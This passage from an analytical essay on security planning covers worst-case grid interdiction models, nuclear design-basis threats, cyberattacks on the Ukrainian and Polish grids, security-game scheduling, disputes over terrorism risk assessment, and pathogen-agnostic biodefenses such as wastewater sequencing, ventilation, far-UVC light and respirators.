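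This guarantee holds whatever the captured machines do, but only if no more than *f* are captured. If all four replicas run the same software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably lets them into all four, just as with the generator controllers. The hospital would need replicas with different software and different administrator passwords, and someone would still have to choose *f*. Extra replicas also don't help if a caller persuades the administrator to sign a bad change, because every honest replica will store it.

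### Computing the most damaging attack

Defenders can also search for the worst attack directly. Brown and colleagues do this with three nested decisions. The defender chooses protections *w*, the attacker then chooses targets *x*, and finally the people who run the system choose how to operate what is left, *y*. If *c(y)* is the cost of operating that way, including the cost of unmet demand, the problem is

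min over *w* of [ max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *c(y)* ] ],

where the protections limit which attacks are possible, and the attack limits what the operators can do.

Consider a tiny grid with two towns. North needs 100 megawatts and South needs 80. Two lines supply each town, and either line can carry everything its town needs, so the grid satisfies the N − 1 rule. Attackers can cut any two lines, and planners can afford to make two lines invulnerable. Working from the inside out:

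1. For each possible attack, the operators send power over the surviving lines to keep as much demand supplied as they can. If attackers cut one northern line, the other carries the full 100 megawatts.
2. For each protection plan, the attackers pick the cuts that leave the operators worst off. With no protection, they cut both northern lines and black out North.
3. The planners choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss.

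| Protected lines | Worst two cuts | Demand lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both northern lines | 100 MW |
| Both northern lines | Both southern lines | 80 MW |
| Both southern lines | Both northern lines | 100 MW |
| One line to each town | No pair causes a loss | 0 MW |

Protecting one line to each town prevents any loss, however many of the other lines attackers cut. Protecting the two lines that attackers would cut first only moves the blackout to South.

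Four lines give only six possible pairs of cuts, few enough to check by hand. Brown and colleagues tried the method on a standard test grid with 69 lines, where attackers could cut four and defenders could protect eight. There are about 864,000 ways to choose four lines out of 69 and over 8 billion ways to choose eight, so they used mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every combination. Without protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 per hour in unmet demand. The best plan reduced this to $421,028, although it protected only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. Protecting all four of those lines and making the best use of the other four protections left a worst case of $538,192, 28% more than under the best plan.

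The model assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the grid perfectly. Brown and colleagues don't consider that assumption far-fetched, because teams of military officers in their exercises often found everything they needed to plan a devastating attack using only public sources.

The calculation involves physics, engineering and optimization, all of which a STEM AI could do. But it needs the number of simultaneous attacks as an input. Brown and colleagues suggest taking this number from intelligence reports, or running the model for a range of numbers and applying common sense. They give ten substations at once in one region as an example of a cautious limit, because they doubt that terrorists could strike more.

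### The nuclear industry's list of attackers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells power plants in writing how large an attack to prepare for. NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines a DBT as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of an adversary that a security system must protect against. The public version, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, includes well-trained attackers in one or several groups, with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but it omits the exact numbers, which are secret.

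This is mostly a capability model. Even the phrase "willing to kill or be killed", which describes attackers' state of mind, works as a worst-case assumption, since it means that a plant can't count on armed guards to deter them. But NRC bases the list on the tactics of real terrorist groups, and its staff review intelligence and write a new assessment every 12 months, according to NRC's *Threat Assessment*. Inspectors then test the plants with mock assaults, a practice that dates back to 1991, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

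Such a list can contain predictions that nobody has checked for years. In the 1990s, the design basis threat was a single team of three attackers, assisted by one insider who would supply information but not take part. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, this had hardly changed since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. The limit on team size was therefore a guess about how well attackers could keep a secret rather than a fact about their capabilities, and the guess proved wrong on September 11, 2001, when nineteen men hijacked four aircraft.

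What to include is still disputed. In June 2026, NRC (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules with broader performance goals aimed at "credible" threats, and estimated that this would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plants could replace their own armed responders with the local police. It adds that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Calling a threat credible means judging how likely someone is to attempt it, and the next section discusses whether anyone can make such judgments well.

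A STEM AI that received the list could look for weaknesses in a plant's fences, doors and guard routes. Without the list, it would have to consider every physically possible force, up to an invading army, which no power company could afford to stop. In this case, defenders need knowledge of attackers mainly to limit what they prepare for.

### What happened when attackers hit power grids

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distribution companies and switched off substations remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. Crews drove to the substations and switched the equipment back on by hand, which restored power within several hours. Power companies keep this manual fallback for storms and broken equipment, and it also worked against this attack.

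Other parts of the attack had no counterpart in ordinary accidents. The attackers struck three companies within about half an hour. They cut the backup power to some control rooms, flooded a call center with fake calls so that customers couldn't report outages, and damaged equipment needed to restore remote control. A storm might cause any of these problems by chance, but the attackers deliberately targeted the means of recovery.

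A second attack in December 2016 cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, and crews again restored it by hand. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents. If that had worked, restoring power by hand might have caused lasting damage. An engineer who plans only for accidents might treat manual switching as safe, while a worst-case analysis would count it as a target.

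Attackers hit Poland's grid on December 29, 2025, during snow and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes sabotage at more than 30 wind and solar farms and at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the companies that manage the local grids but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the national grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped. The reserves that protect the grid from ordinary breakdowns would also have covered the loss of power from this attack.

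Those breakdowns would never have disabled the controls at all 30 farms on the same day. If each farm had a one in 1,000 chance of losing its controls on a given day, and they failed independently, the chance of all 30 failing that day would be 10⁻⁹⁰. The attackers managed it because the farms shared weaknesses. They erased the records that could have shown exactly how they got in, but many devices still had default passwords, and companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. The attack also reached three times as many sites as the ten substations that Brown and colleagues had offered as a cautious limit. They were thinking of people who had to travel to their targets, while these attackers worked remotely.

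A smaller heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents, lost its steam turbine and water treatment in the same campaign. Its operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The investigators traced the intrusion partly to a network misconfiguration that is common in Poland. This plant had staff on site, but substations at wind and solar farms usually don't, so someone has to drive there before they can be operated manually.

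Security software, not redundancy, stopped the attack at the large heating plant. It recognized the attackers' data-destroying program as malicious and blocked it. Such software relies heavily on records of how earlier attackers behaved, which accident data can't supply.

An attacker can cause trouble by hitting a single target. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, August 2026) reports that a British plant was out of action for four days. The plant was a small generator, according to Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026). The N − 1 rule is meant to protect customers from losses of that size, but it does nothing for the plant's owner.

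Investigators still disagree about who attacked Poland. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that analysts connect with Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Whichever group was responsible, the farms need new passwords and the heating plants need better-separated networks. Identifying the group would matter more for guessing where it will strike next.

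## Can preparing for the worst case replace predicting attackers?

Defenders don't have to guess where attackers will strike if they can limit the damage from a strike anywhere. Planners do this for a power grid by working out which lines to protect. Defenders who can't protect every target at once can also move their protection between targets at random.

### One guard and two rooms

Suppose the hospital has one night guard and two rooms worth robbing, a pharmacy with drugs worth 10 (in thousands of dollars) and a storeroom with equipment worth 4. Thieves will break into one room, and will get nothing if the guard is there. If the guard always stays in the pharmacy, thieves who notice will take the equipment. The hospital can do better if the guard picks a room at random each night, choosing the pharmacy with probability *p*:

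- A break-in at the pharmacy then costs the hospital 10 × (1 − *p*) on average.
- A break-in at the storeroom costs 4 × *p* on average.

A higher *p* makes the pharmacy safer and the storeroom less safe. The larger of the two expected losses is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 10/14, or about 71%. The hospital then expects to lose about 2.9 whichever room the thieves choose.

Game theorists call this a *minimax* strategy, because it minimizes the maximum expected loss. It requires no beliefs about the thieves' minds. It works even if they learn the 71% figure, as long as they can't tell where the guard is on the night of the break-in.

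Thieves can also guarantee themselves an expected gain of about 2.9, wherever the guard is, by choosing the pharmacy with probability 4/14. No schedule can therefore guarantee the hospital a smaller expected loss. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that the two sides' best guarantees match in this way in every two-player *zero-sum game*, where each side gains exactly what the other loses, as long as the number of choices is finite.

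Predicting where the thieves will go could reduce the loss further. If police records show that they choose the pharmacy nine times in ten, a guard who never leaves it cuts the expected loss to 0.4. But if the thieves adapt and go to the storeroom, the hospital loses 4, which is more than under the random schedule. On these figures, relying on the records gives a lower expected loss unless the chance of adaptation is above about 68%. But that chance depends partly on the guard, because the records describe thieves who faced a different schedule, and a guard who never leaves the pharmacy gives them a reason to change.

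### When attackers want different things

To calculate the random schedule, the hospital's managers need a list of the rooms thieves could enter, the loss from a theft in each, and how reliably a guard prevents that loss. The limit of 2.9 holds even if thieves value the rooms differently, because the calculation uses only the hospital's losses.

Finding the best schedule against such thieves requires knowing their preferences. Suppose they can sell the equipment for 8 but the drugs for only 2. If the guard spends 21% of nights in the pharmacy, the thieves expect 2 × 0.79 = 1.58 from the drugs and 8 × 0.21 = 1.68 from the equipment. They choose the equipment in the storeroom, where the guard usually is, and the hospital loses only 4 × 0.21 = 0.84 on average. But if the managers are wrong and the thieves want the drugs, the hospital loses 10 × 0.79 = 7.9 on average.

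Researchers model this situation as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender commits to a schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. The usual solution assumes a *perfectly rational* attacker, who always picks the target with the highest expected gain. In a zero-sum game, that target is also the one that hurts the defender most. When the two sides value targets differently, a careless attacker may pick one that hurts the defender more, so a schedule designed for a rational attacker can do badly. The attacker may also be unable to watch the guards, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) offers a separate model for that case.

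### Security games in use

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR, which solves such games to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. A related program, IRIS, helps assign air marshals to flights, and another, GUARDS, helps assign airport security staff to tasks. All three assume perfectly rational attackers, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) note in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using in 2011 to schedule boat patrols in Boston, allows for attackers who make mistakes. For wildlife patrols, researchers built PAWS, which uses records of past poaching to suggest where rangers should go.

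There is little evidence of how well these programs work against real attackers. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) points out that nobody could run controlled experiments on terrorists, and says that only one system, TRUSTS, had been "truly evaluated in the field". TRUSTS schedules ticket inspections on public transport, where fare evaders are common enough to study. Most other evidence comes from volunteers playing games.

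### Do models of human choice protect targets better?

The best-known model of imperfect attackers is *quantal response*, which assumes that they usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones, especially when the difference is small. If target *t* offers an expected gain of *Uₜ*, the probability that an attacker chooses it is proportional to *e*^(λ*Uₜ*). When λ is 0, attackers choose at random, and as λ grows, they choose the best target more consistently.

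This matters for the guard who spends 21% of nights in the pharmacy, because the thieves value their two options nearly equally. With λ at 0.76, a value researchers estimated from earlier experiments, the model predicts that thieves will try the pharmacy 48% of the time. The hospital would then lose about 4.2 on average, more than under the minimax schedule. If its managers believed the model, they would have the guard spend about 48% of nights in the pharmacy instead of 21%.

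In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues proposed a compromise called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose from attackers' mistakes without predicting those mistakes. At its usual setting, an attacker who departs from their best choice can't reduce the defender's payoff by more than they reduce their own. Other settings bring MATCH closer to minimax or to the solution for a rational attacker. The defender still needs to know what attackers want, but not how they think.

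| Schedule | Share of nights in the pharmacy | Expected loss if thieves try for the equipment | Expected loss if they try for the drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational attacker | 21% | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Quantal response | 48% | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| MATCH | 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Minimax | 71% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH in 2012 with 363 people recruited online, who played 8,823 games. Three guards protected eight gates, and each player chose one gate to attack after seeing each gate's reward, penalty and chance of being guarded. Players earned or lost 15 cents per point in a sample of their games. MATCH did at least as well as quantal response in over 90% of the 104 sets of rewards, even though the researchers had tuned only the quantal response model.

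*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reversed that result with a better behavioral model. It replaced the expected gain with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. The choices of 33 people showed that guards strongly deterred players. A rise of ten percentage points in the chance of meeting one put players off as much as losing about 2.7 points of reward. The new model's predictions fitted players' choices in 51% of 100 other sets of rewards, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

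In the main comparison, the new model gave the defender significantly better results than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of rewards, worse results in one, and no clear difference in the other eight. Nguyen and colleagues had picked sets for which the competing methods recommended noticeably different schedules, so the typical advantage is probably smaller. When they improved MATCH using their own model of players' preferences, the new model did better in only five sets and worse in three.

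They also tested current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who played more rationally than the online workers. The behavioral model still significantly outperformed a schedule designed for perfectly rational attackers, but its advantage over MATCH was smaller.

These experiments show that even a crude model of human choice can improve a defense, at least when the players resemble the people whose choices the researchers measured. Real attackers may have weeks to plan and much more to lose than a small bonus, and poachers return to the same forest many times. Researchers who later studied repeated games found that the 2013 model could lead to very poor defenses. They linked this to its assumption that people's sense of a probability rises in proportion to the actual probability. A newer model drops that assumption and also accounts for whether an attacker's earlier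 attempts succeeded. Researchers are still looking for ways to limit the damage from a mistaken model, and *Beyond Best Response* (2026) proposes quantal response as insurance against such damage.

A STEM AI could use the 2013 model if people measured the three weights and supplied them as numbers. The weights describe an average over many people and don't explain why anyone fears guards. But people would have to keep measuring the weights, because attackers' habits change.

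### Can experts estimate the probability of an attack?

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008) describes how it worked. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a target or obtaining a pathogen. A computer model multiplied these probabilities together, then by the expected harm. DHS had adapted the method from safety studies of nuclear reactors.

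DHS asked for an outside review of its bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) objected to treating terrorists' decisions like random events. The reviewers argued that the probability that terrorists choose a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". They recommended models that work out which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims, and advised against basing any decisions on DHS's assessment until DHS had corrected it.

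Parnell and colleagues, all members of the review committee, use the attacks of September 11, 2001 to illustrate the problem. Experts would have given low probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aircraft as its weapon. Multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is less decisive than it seems, because a model with thousands of possible attacks should give each one a low probability, and the total risk could still be high. But it does show that ranking scenarios separately can hide the danger from an attacker who needs only one of them to work.

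DHS (2008) replied that its experts had taken terrorists' intelligence into account when estimating the probabilities. It accepted only one of the mathematical errors the committee alleged, and said that error hadn't affected the results. DHS also criticized the proposed alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm, when even the US government can't always predict that. This is a reasonable objection to using such a model as a forecast. But a worst-case guarantee still holds if terrorists are less capable than it assumes, although defenders may have spent money protecting against attacks that nobody could carry out.

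The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis* over a common formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula leaves out links between its parts. Suppose the lock on the hospital's pharmacy fails on half of all nights, and thieves check the door and break in whenever it has failed. An analyst who estimates the two probabilities separately, at one half each, and multiplies them would expect break-ins on a quarter of nights, but they happen on half.

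Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend expert probability estimates, partly because the alternative is often vague language. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant a 65% chance, but State Department officials had understood a much lower one. When Kent asked the other analysts who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, and recommend estimating probabilities under current defenses and revising the estimates when the defenses change.

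Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that revision isn't enough, because attackers may know things that the analysts don't. In their main example, attackers can strike one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an unprotected port kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both. An analyst who expects attackers to choose the port with the better odds would put all the protection at B.

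That is the right choice if the attackers know no more than the analyst. But they may be able to find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. The expected deaths follow from Brown and Cox's figures:

| What attackers can find out in advance | All protection at B | Protection at both ports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
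| Whether each attack would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know which row applies minimize the largest expected loss, which here means protecting both ports. The defender still needs to know what attackers could find out, but nothing else about them. If attackers can find out nothing, this caution adds 60,000 expected deaths.

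Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another of their invented examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks, even though type B works better for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with type A and 91% with type B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% and 10% of the time. Type A has the higher overall rate because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary ones carried out nearly all of type B. A defender who looked only at the overall rates might strengthen protection against type A, which could push attackers toward type B and roughly double their success rate.

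Ezell objected that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems, and that analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that nobody can account for facts they don't have. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict political events slightly worse than random guessing. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments found people who did much better than chance. But those tournaments covered public events, and forecasters may do worse on secret plots.

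Both sides had reasons to defend their methods. Brown had served on the review committee and helped develop the worst-case grid model, while Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS. Brown and Cox show that analysts can't safely treat terrorists' choices like equipment failures, but they invented their numbers, so they don't show how often real estimates lead to bad decisions. Ezell and colleagues show that a judgment is clearer in numbers than in words, but their Yugoslavia example shows how far experts can disagree while agreeing to the same sentence.

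### How much protection is worth buying?

Worst-case analysis is more useful for deciding where to put protection than how much to buy. A second guard would reduce the hospital's expected loss per break-in from about $2,900 to zero. If the guard costs $60,000 a year, the expense would be justified only if the hospital had about 21 or more break-ins a year. The floor plan doesn't show how often thieves will come, so managers have to estimate that, even if they don't predict which room thieves will target.

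Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made the opposite criticism of the DHS assessment from the review committee's, saying that it emphasized catastrophic scenarios and paid little attention to what is known about terrorists' intentions. The Center argued that such an assessment can't be used to judge how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or natural epidemics. A government that prepared for the worst case of every threat would run out of money, so it needs at least a rough idea of which attacks people are likely to attempt.

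This may help explain why analysts still use estimated probabilities despite the criticism. GAO, which audits US government programs for Congress, later found that DHS was still using the bioterrorism assessment to choose research projects, and had updated its data on eight agents since 2010. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 publications, found that most still define terrorism risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Some researchers combine the two approaches in *adversarial risk analysis*, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume each side knows what the other knows.

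### Attacks that nobody listed

Neither prediction nor worst-case analysis helps with an attack missing from the list. Suppose the hospital also has a laboratory with a microscope worth 20 that the managers forgot to list. The guard never goes there, so the hospital loses 20 under every schedule in the table if a thief finds it. An expert asked to estimate the probability of each listed break-in would have missed it too. The DHS assessment had a similar limit, since it covered 27 natural pathogens and only one engineered one. The National Research Council asked for a quick way to assess new or poorly understood agents as they appeared.

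Defenders can leave fewer gaps by listing kinds of damage instead of methods of attack. The grid model covers any attack that disables a given number of lines, whether the attacker uses explosives or a stolen password, much as a cryptographic proof covers any algorithm within its limits. The hospital could plan for losing everything in its pharmacy and keep spare drugs in another building, which would help after a theft, a fire or something nobody had thought of. Brown and Cox similarly recommend that national infrastructure planners spend less effort guessing where the risk is greatest and more keeping services running after severe damage. Someone still has to think of everything the hospital could lose, because spare drugs won't help if a thief copies the patient records.

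## Can biological defenses work against any pathogen, whoever releases it?

Some defenses against disease are *pathogen-agnostic*, meaning they work against many or all disease agents, so nobody has to know in advance which one will appear. Others, such as a smallpox vaccine, are *threat-specific*, meaning they work against an agent that someone has already identified.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) makes a well-known case for relying mainly on defenses that work against any pathogen. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to single-handedly cause a pandemic. He would delay them by restricting access to dangerous information and materials, detect outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or air samples, and stop infections with physical barriers rather than medicine.

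### Defenses against listed threats

In 2003, after someone had mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the US government set up BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities. Workers collect the filters, and laboratories test them for the genetic material of a short list of agents. Detecting a release can take a day and a half. By 2014 the system had produced about 150 positive results, none of them from an attack. Harmless relatives of the listed agents live in soil and can trigger the tests.

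Targeted testing has also worked. In 2013 Israel's sewage monitoring program, which looked specifically for poliovirus, found it in the town of Rahat. Health officials began mass vaccination, and no child was paralyzed. The program succeeded because people already knew the virus, had a sensitive test for it and had a vaccine ready.

Targeted tests can detect a tiny amount of a pathogen because they copy one chosen stretch of its genetic material millions of times, but they miss any pathogen that lacks that stretch. Esvelt thinks they can't be the main means of detection, because an adversary might use an agent that nobody is testing for.

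### Sequencing everything in the sample

*Metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, most of which comes from harmless bacteria. Software looks for fragments whose share of the sample keeps multiplying from week to week. Any pathogen has to grow like this to cause a pandemic, even a virus like HIV that takes years to make people ill.

Sensitivity depends on how rare the virus's fragments are. SecureBio's *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater* defines RA(1%) as the share of all fragments that come from a virus when 1% of people are infected with it. If a laboratory reads *N* fragments and a fraction *p* of people are infected, it should see about

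*N* × RA(1%) × (*p* / 0.01)

fragments of the virus. Suppose RA(1%) is one in ten million and the laboratory reads 25 billion fragments, roughly what one run of a large modern machine produces. It would see 2,500 viral fragments with 1% of people infected and 100 with 0.04% infected. If 100 are enough to raise an alarm, the system works while 9,996 people in 10,000 are still healthy.

The result depends heavily on RA(1%), which Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues studied for 11 viruses in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, using data from four earlier projects. If RA(1%) were ten times lower, the same alarm would come at 0.4%, which is ten days later for a virus that doubles every three days. A laboratory could make up the difference by sequencing ten times as much, at nearly ten times the cost, or by finding cleaner samples. McLaren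 (2026) explains in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that when SecureBio's researchers studied airplane sewage, they already knew that detection can depend less on whose waste they sample than on how much other microbes obscure the virus.

Nasal swabs contain far less bacterial material than sewage, and a laboratory can pool hundreds of them and sequence the mixture. But a pool represents only the people who gave swabs. With 300 volunteers, the chance that at least one is infected is about 95% when 1% of the population has the virus, but only 26% when 0.1% does. Sewage sampling complements swabs because one sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people.

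These systems now exist at a modest scale. CASPER, an American sewage sequencing network, released data from 1,206 samples taken at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), now part of SecureBio, reported a $3.03 million grant to expand to three large sequencing runs a week. Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at air travel hubs could cost as little as tens of millions.

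Esvelt's claim that neither adversaries nor natural pandemics could evade such a system is too strong for existing networks, since a pathogen can spread for some time before it reaches a sampled site or produces enough fragments to notice. Growth alone also doesn't show that something is dangerous, so people have to investigate what the software flags. And the method can't warn of the kind of attack BioWatch was built for, in which an agent harms only those present at its release, because such an agent never multiplies through the population.

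### Cleaner air, ultraviolet light and respirators

Filters and ventilation remove airborne particles without identifying them. A standard simplified model shows what this achieves. Let one *dose* be the amount of virus that infects 63% of the people who inhale it. If an infectious person breathes out *E* doses an hour into a room of volume *V*, and the room gets *A* complete changes of clean air an hour, someone who breathes in air at rate *b* for time *t* inhales

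*d* = *E* × *b* × *t* / (*V* × *A*)

doses, and becomes infected with probability 1 − *e*^(−*d*).

Suppose a patient spends an hour with one infectious person in the hospital's waiting room, which holds 200 cubic meters of air. The patient breathes half a cubic meter an hour.

| Clean air changes per hour | Risk if *E* is 50 | Risk if *E* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 39% |
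| 20 | 0.6% | 12% |

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has recommended at least five air changes an hour since 2023. Esvelt notes that airliners have more than 20, but that matching that rate in buildings is expensive and often noisy.

Ultraviolet light could do the same without moving the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers point them at the upper part of a room. *Far-UVC* light has a shorter wavelength, between about 200 and 230 nanometers. Protein absorbs it so strongly that it hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin or the film of tears over the eye, but viruses and bacteria are small enough for it to damage them. Far-UVC lamps could therefore disinfect a room while shining on the people in it.

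By Esvelt's figures, every 1 to 2 millijoules of far-UVC light per square centimeter kills about 90% of airborne pathogens. In 2022, one international body's safety guideline limited people's exposure to 23 millijoules per square centimeter a day, while an American body allowed 478 on the skin. Spread over eight hours, the lower limit is equivalent to about 3 to 7 air changes an hour, and the higher one to about 70 to 140. The effect would be smaller in real rooms, because furniture casts shadows and air mixes unevenly. Most of the case for far-UVC depends on long-term safety studies, including studies of the ozone that the lamps produce.

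The evidence that ultraviolet light kills airborne viruses is much stronger than the evidence that it keeps people healthy. In 2024, researchers at Columbia University reported that far-UVC lamps had reduced infectious airborne virus by more than 99% in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages. But in a randomized trial published in 2025, Shoubridge and colleagues put germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of Australian nursing homes, and their main analysis found no significant drop in respiratory infections. A secondary analysis found about 12% fewer infections per week. Residents also spend time in their bedrooms and close to their caregivers, where lamps in shared areas do little to protect them.

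Respirators protect people wherever they go. A reusable one has a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. A hospital whose 5,000 employees each used two disposable masks a day would need a million masks for 100 days. Many hospitals ran out during COVID-19. The hospital could instead buy 5,000 reusable respirators in advance and store spare filters.

Esvelt wants better protective equipment for essential workers, who by his count make up just over 10% of the US population. In his example, a person with measles exposes someone in a small room to as many as 10,000 infectious particles. A well-fitted respirator with a battery-powered fan and a high-grade filter would let through between one and six of them. In 2022 no manufacturer offered a version that was cheap, hard to misuse and comfortable enough for months of work. He thinks it should also leave the face visible and perhaps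 even be stylish. Designing such a respirator requires knowing a good deal about its wearers, but it can be done without knowing anything about potential attackers.

### Vaccines and drugs prepared in advance

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions for making part of a virus, usually one protein. Manufacturers can target a different virus by changing only the instructions, while keeping the same factory and the same fatty particles. Such a *platform* isn't tied to a particular pathogen until an outbreak begins, when manufacturers use it to make a vaccine against that specific threat.

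Scientists can design a vaccine in less than a day once they have sequenced the virus, but testing, producing and distributing it takes far longer. The first COVID-19 vaccine reached the US market about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and the G7 governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Esvelt points out that the omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. Political support has also weakened. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying it would favor other platforms.

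Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs target something that many viruses share. Remdesivir, for example, interferes with the enzyme that a large group of viruses use to copy themselves. Scientists had already tried it against Ebola, so it was available for testing soon after COVID-19 appeared. In a large trial, it cut the median recovery time of hospital patients from 15 days to 10. It didn't stop the virus from spreading. Esvelt supports stockpiling drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, but considers them unreliable against an adversary who knows about them and picks or alters an agent to evade them.

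### What a deliberate release changes

A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, at a time nobody chose, with a pathogen nobody selected to evade a test. Esvelt discussed how a deliberate attack differs in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. In a passage that Huie quotes in *AI and bio-terrorism*, Esvelt recommends assuming an adversary who is smarter than the defender, has better resources and future technology, and has studied the defenses. He prefers physical barriers to medicine because he plans for this worst-case attacker.

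Epidemic arithmetic supports much of that preference. Let *N₀* be the number of people infected at the start and *R* the average number of people each infected person infects. If defenders hold *R* below 1, the outbreak dies out after about *N₀* / (1 − *R*) total infections. With *R* at 0.8, one initial infection leads to a total of about five, and 100 lead to about 500. Someone who releases a pathogen in several cities raises *N₀* but doesn't change *R*. Clean air, ultraviolet light and respirators work by lowering *R*, so they protect each building as well as they would in a natural outbreak.

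Getting *R* below 1 is hard. Suppose it starts at 3, half of all infections happen in buildings with lamps, and the lamps prevent 90% of those. *R* then falls only to 1.65, and respirators or fewer meetings would still have to prevent about 40% of the remaining infections.

Defenses that have to be developed after an outbreak starts, such as new vaccines, help less against a deliberate release, because an attacker can infect many people at the start. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days. One initial infection would become about a million, and 100 would become about 100 million, though in reality growth would slow before then. A vaccine that arrived on day 100 could still save many people in the first case, but far fewer in the second.

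Detection is less useful when many cities are infected at once, but it still helps. These cities get little warning, whereas an alarm in a single city where an outbreak starts can give others weeks to prepare. But the same unfamiliar genetic fragments would turn up at several monitoring sites together, and Esvelt notes that a network can recognize this before any single site could be sure.

Planners set many thresholds with natural disease in mind. The CDC's five air changes an hour work well against the milder virus in the waiting-room table and poorly against the other one. Planners also assume that contact tracers can keep up with new cases, and hospitals often plan to use nurses and ventilators from regions the outbreak hasn't reached. An attacker who strikes many places, or waits until hospital beds are already full, makes these assumptions false even if every test and filter works.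 Planners can check for this by running their models with many simultaneous outbreaks, much as Brown and colleagues varied the number of simultaneous attacks on a power grid.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

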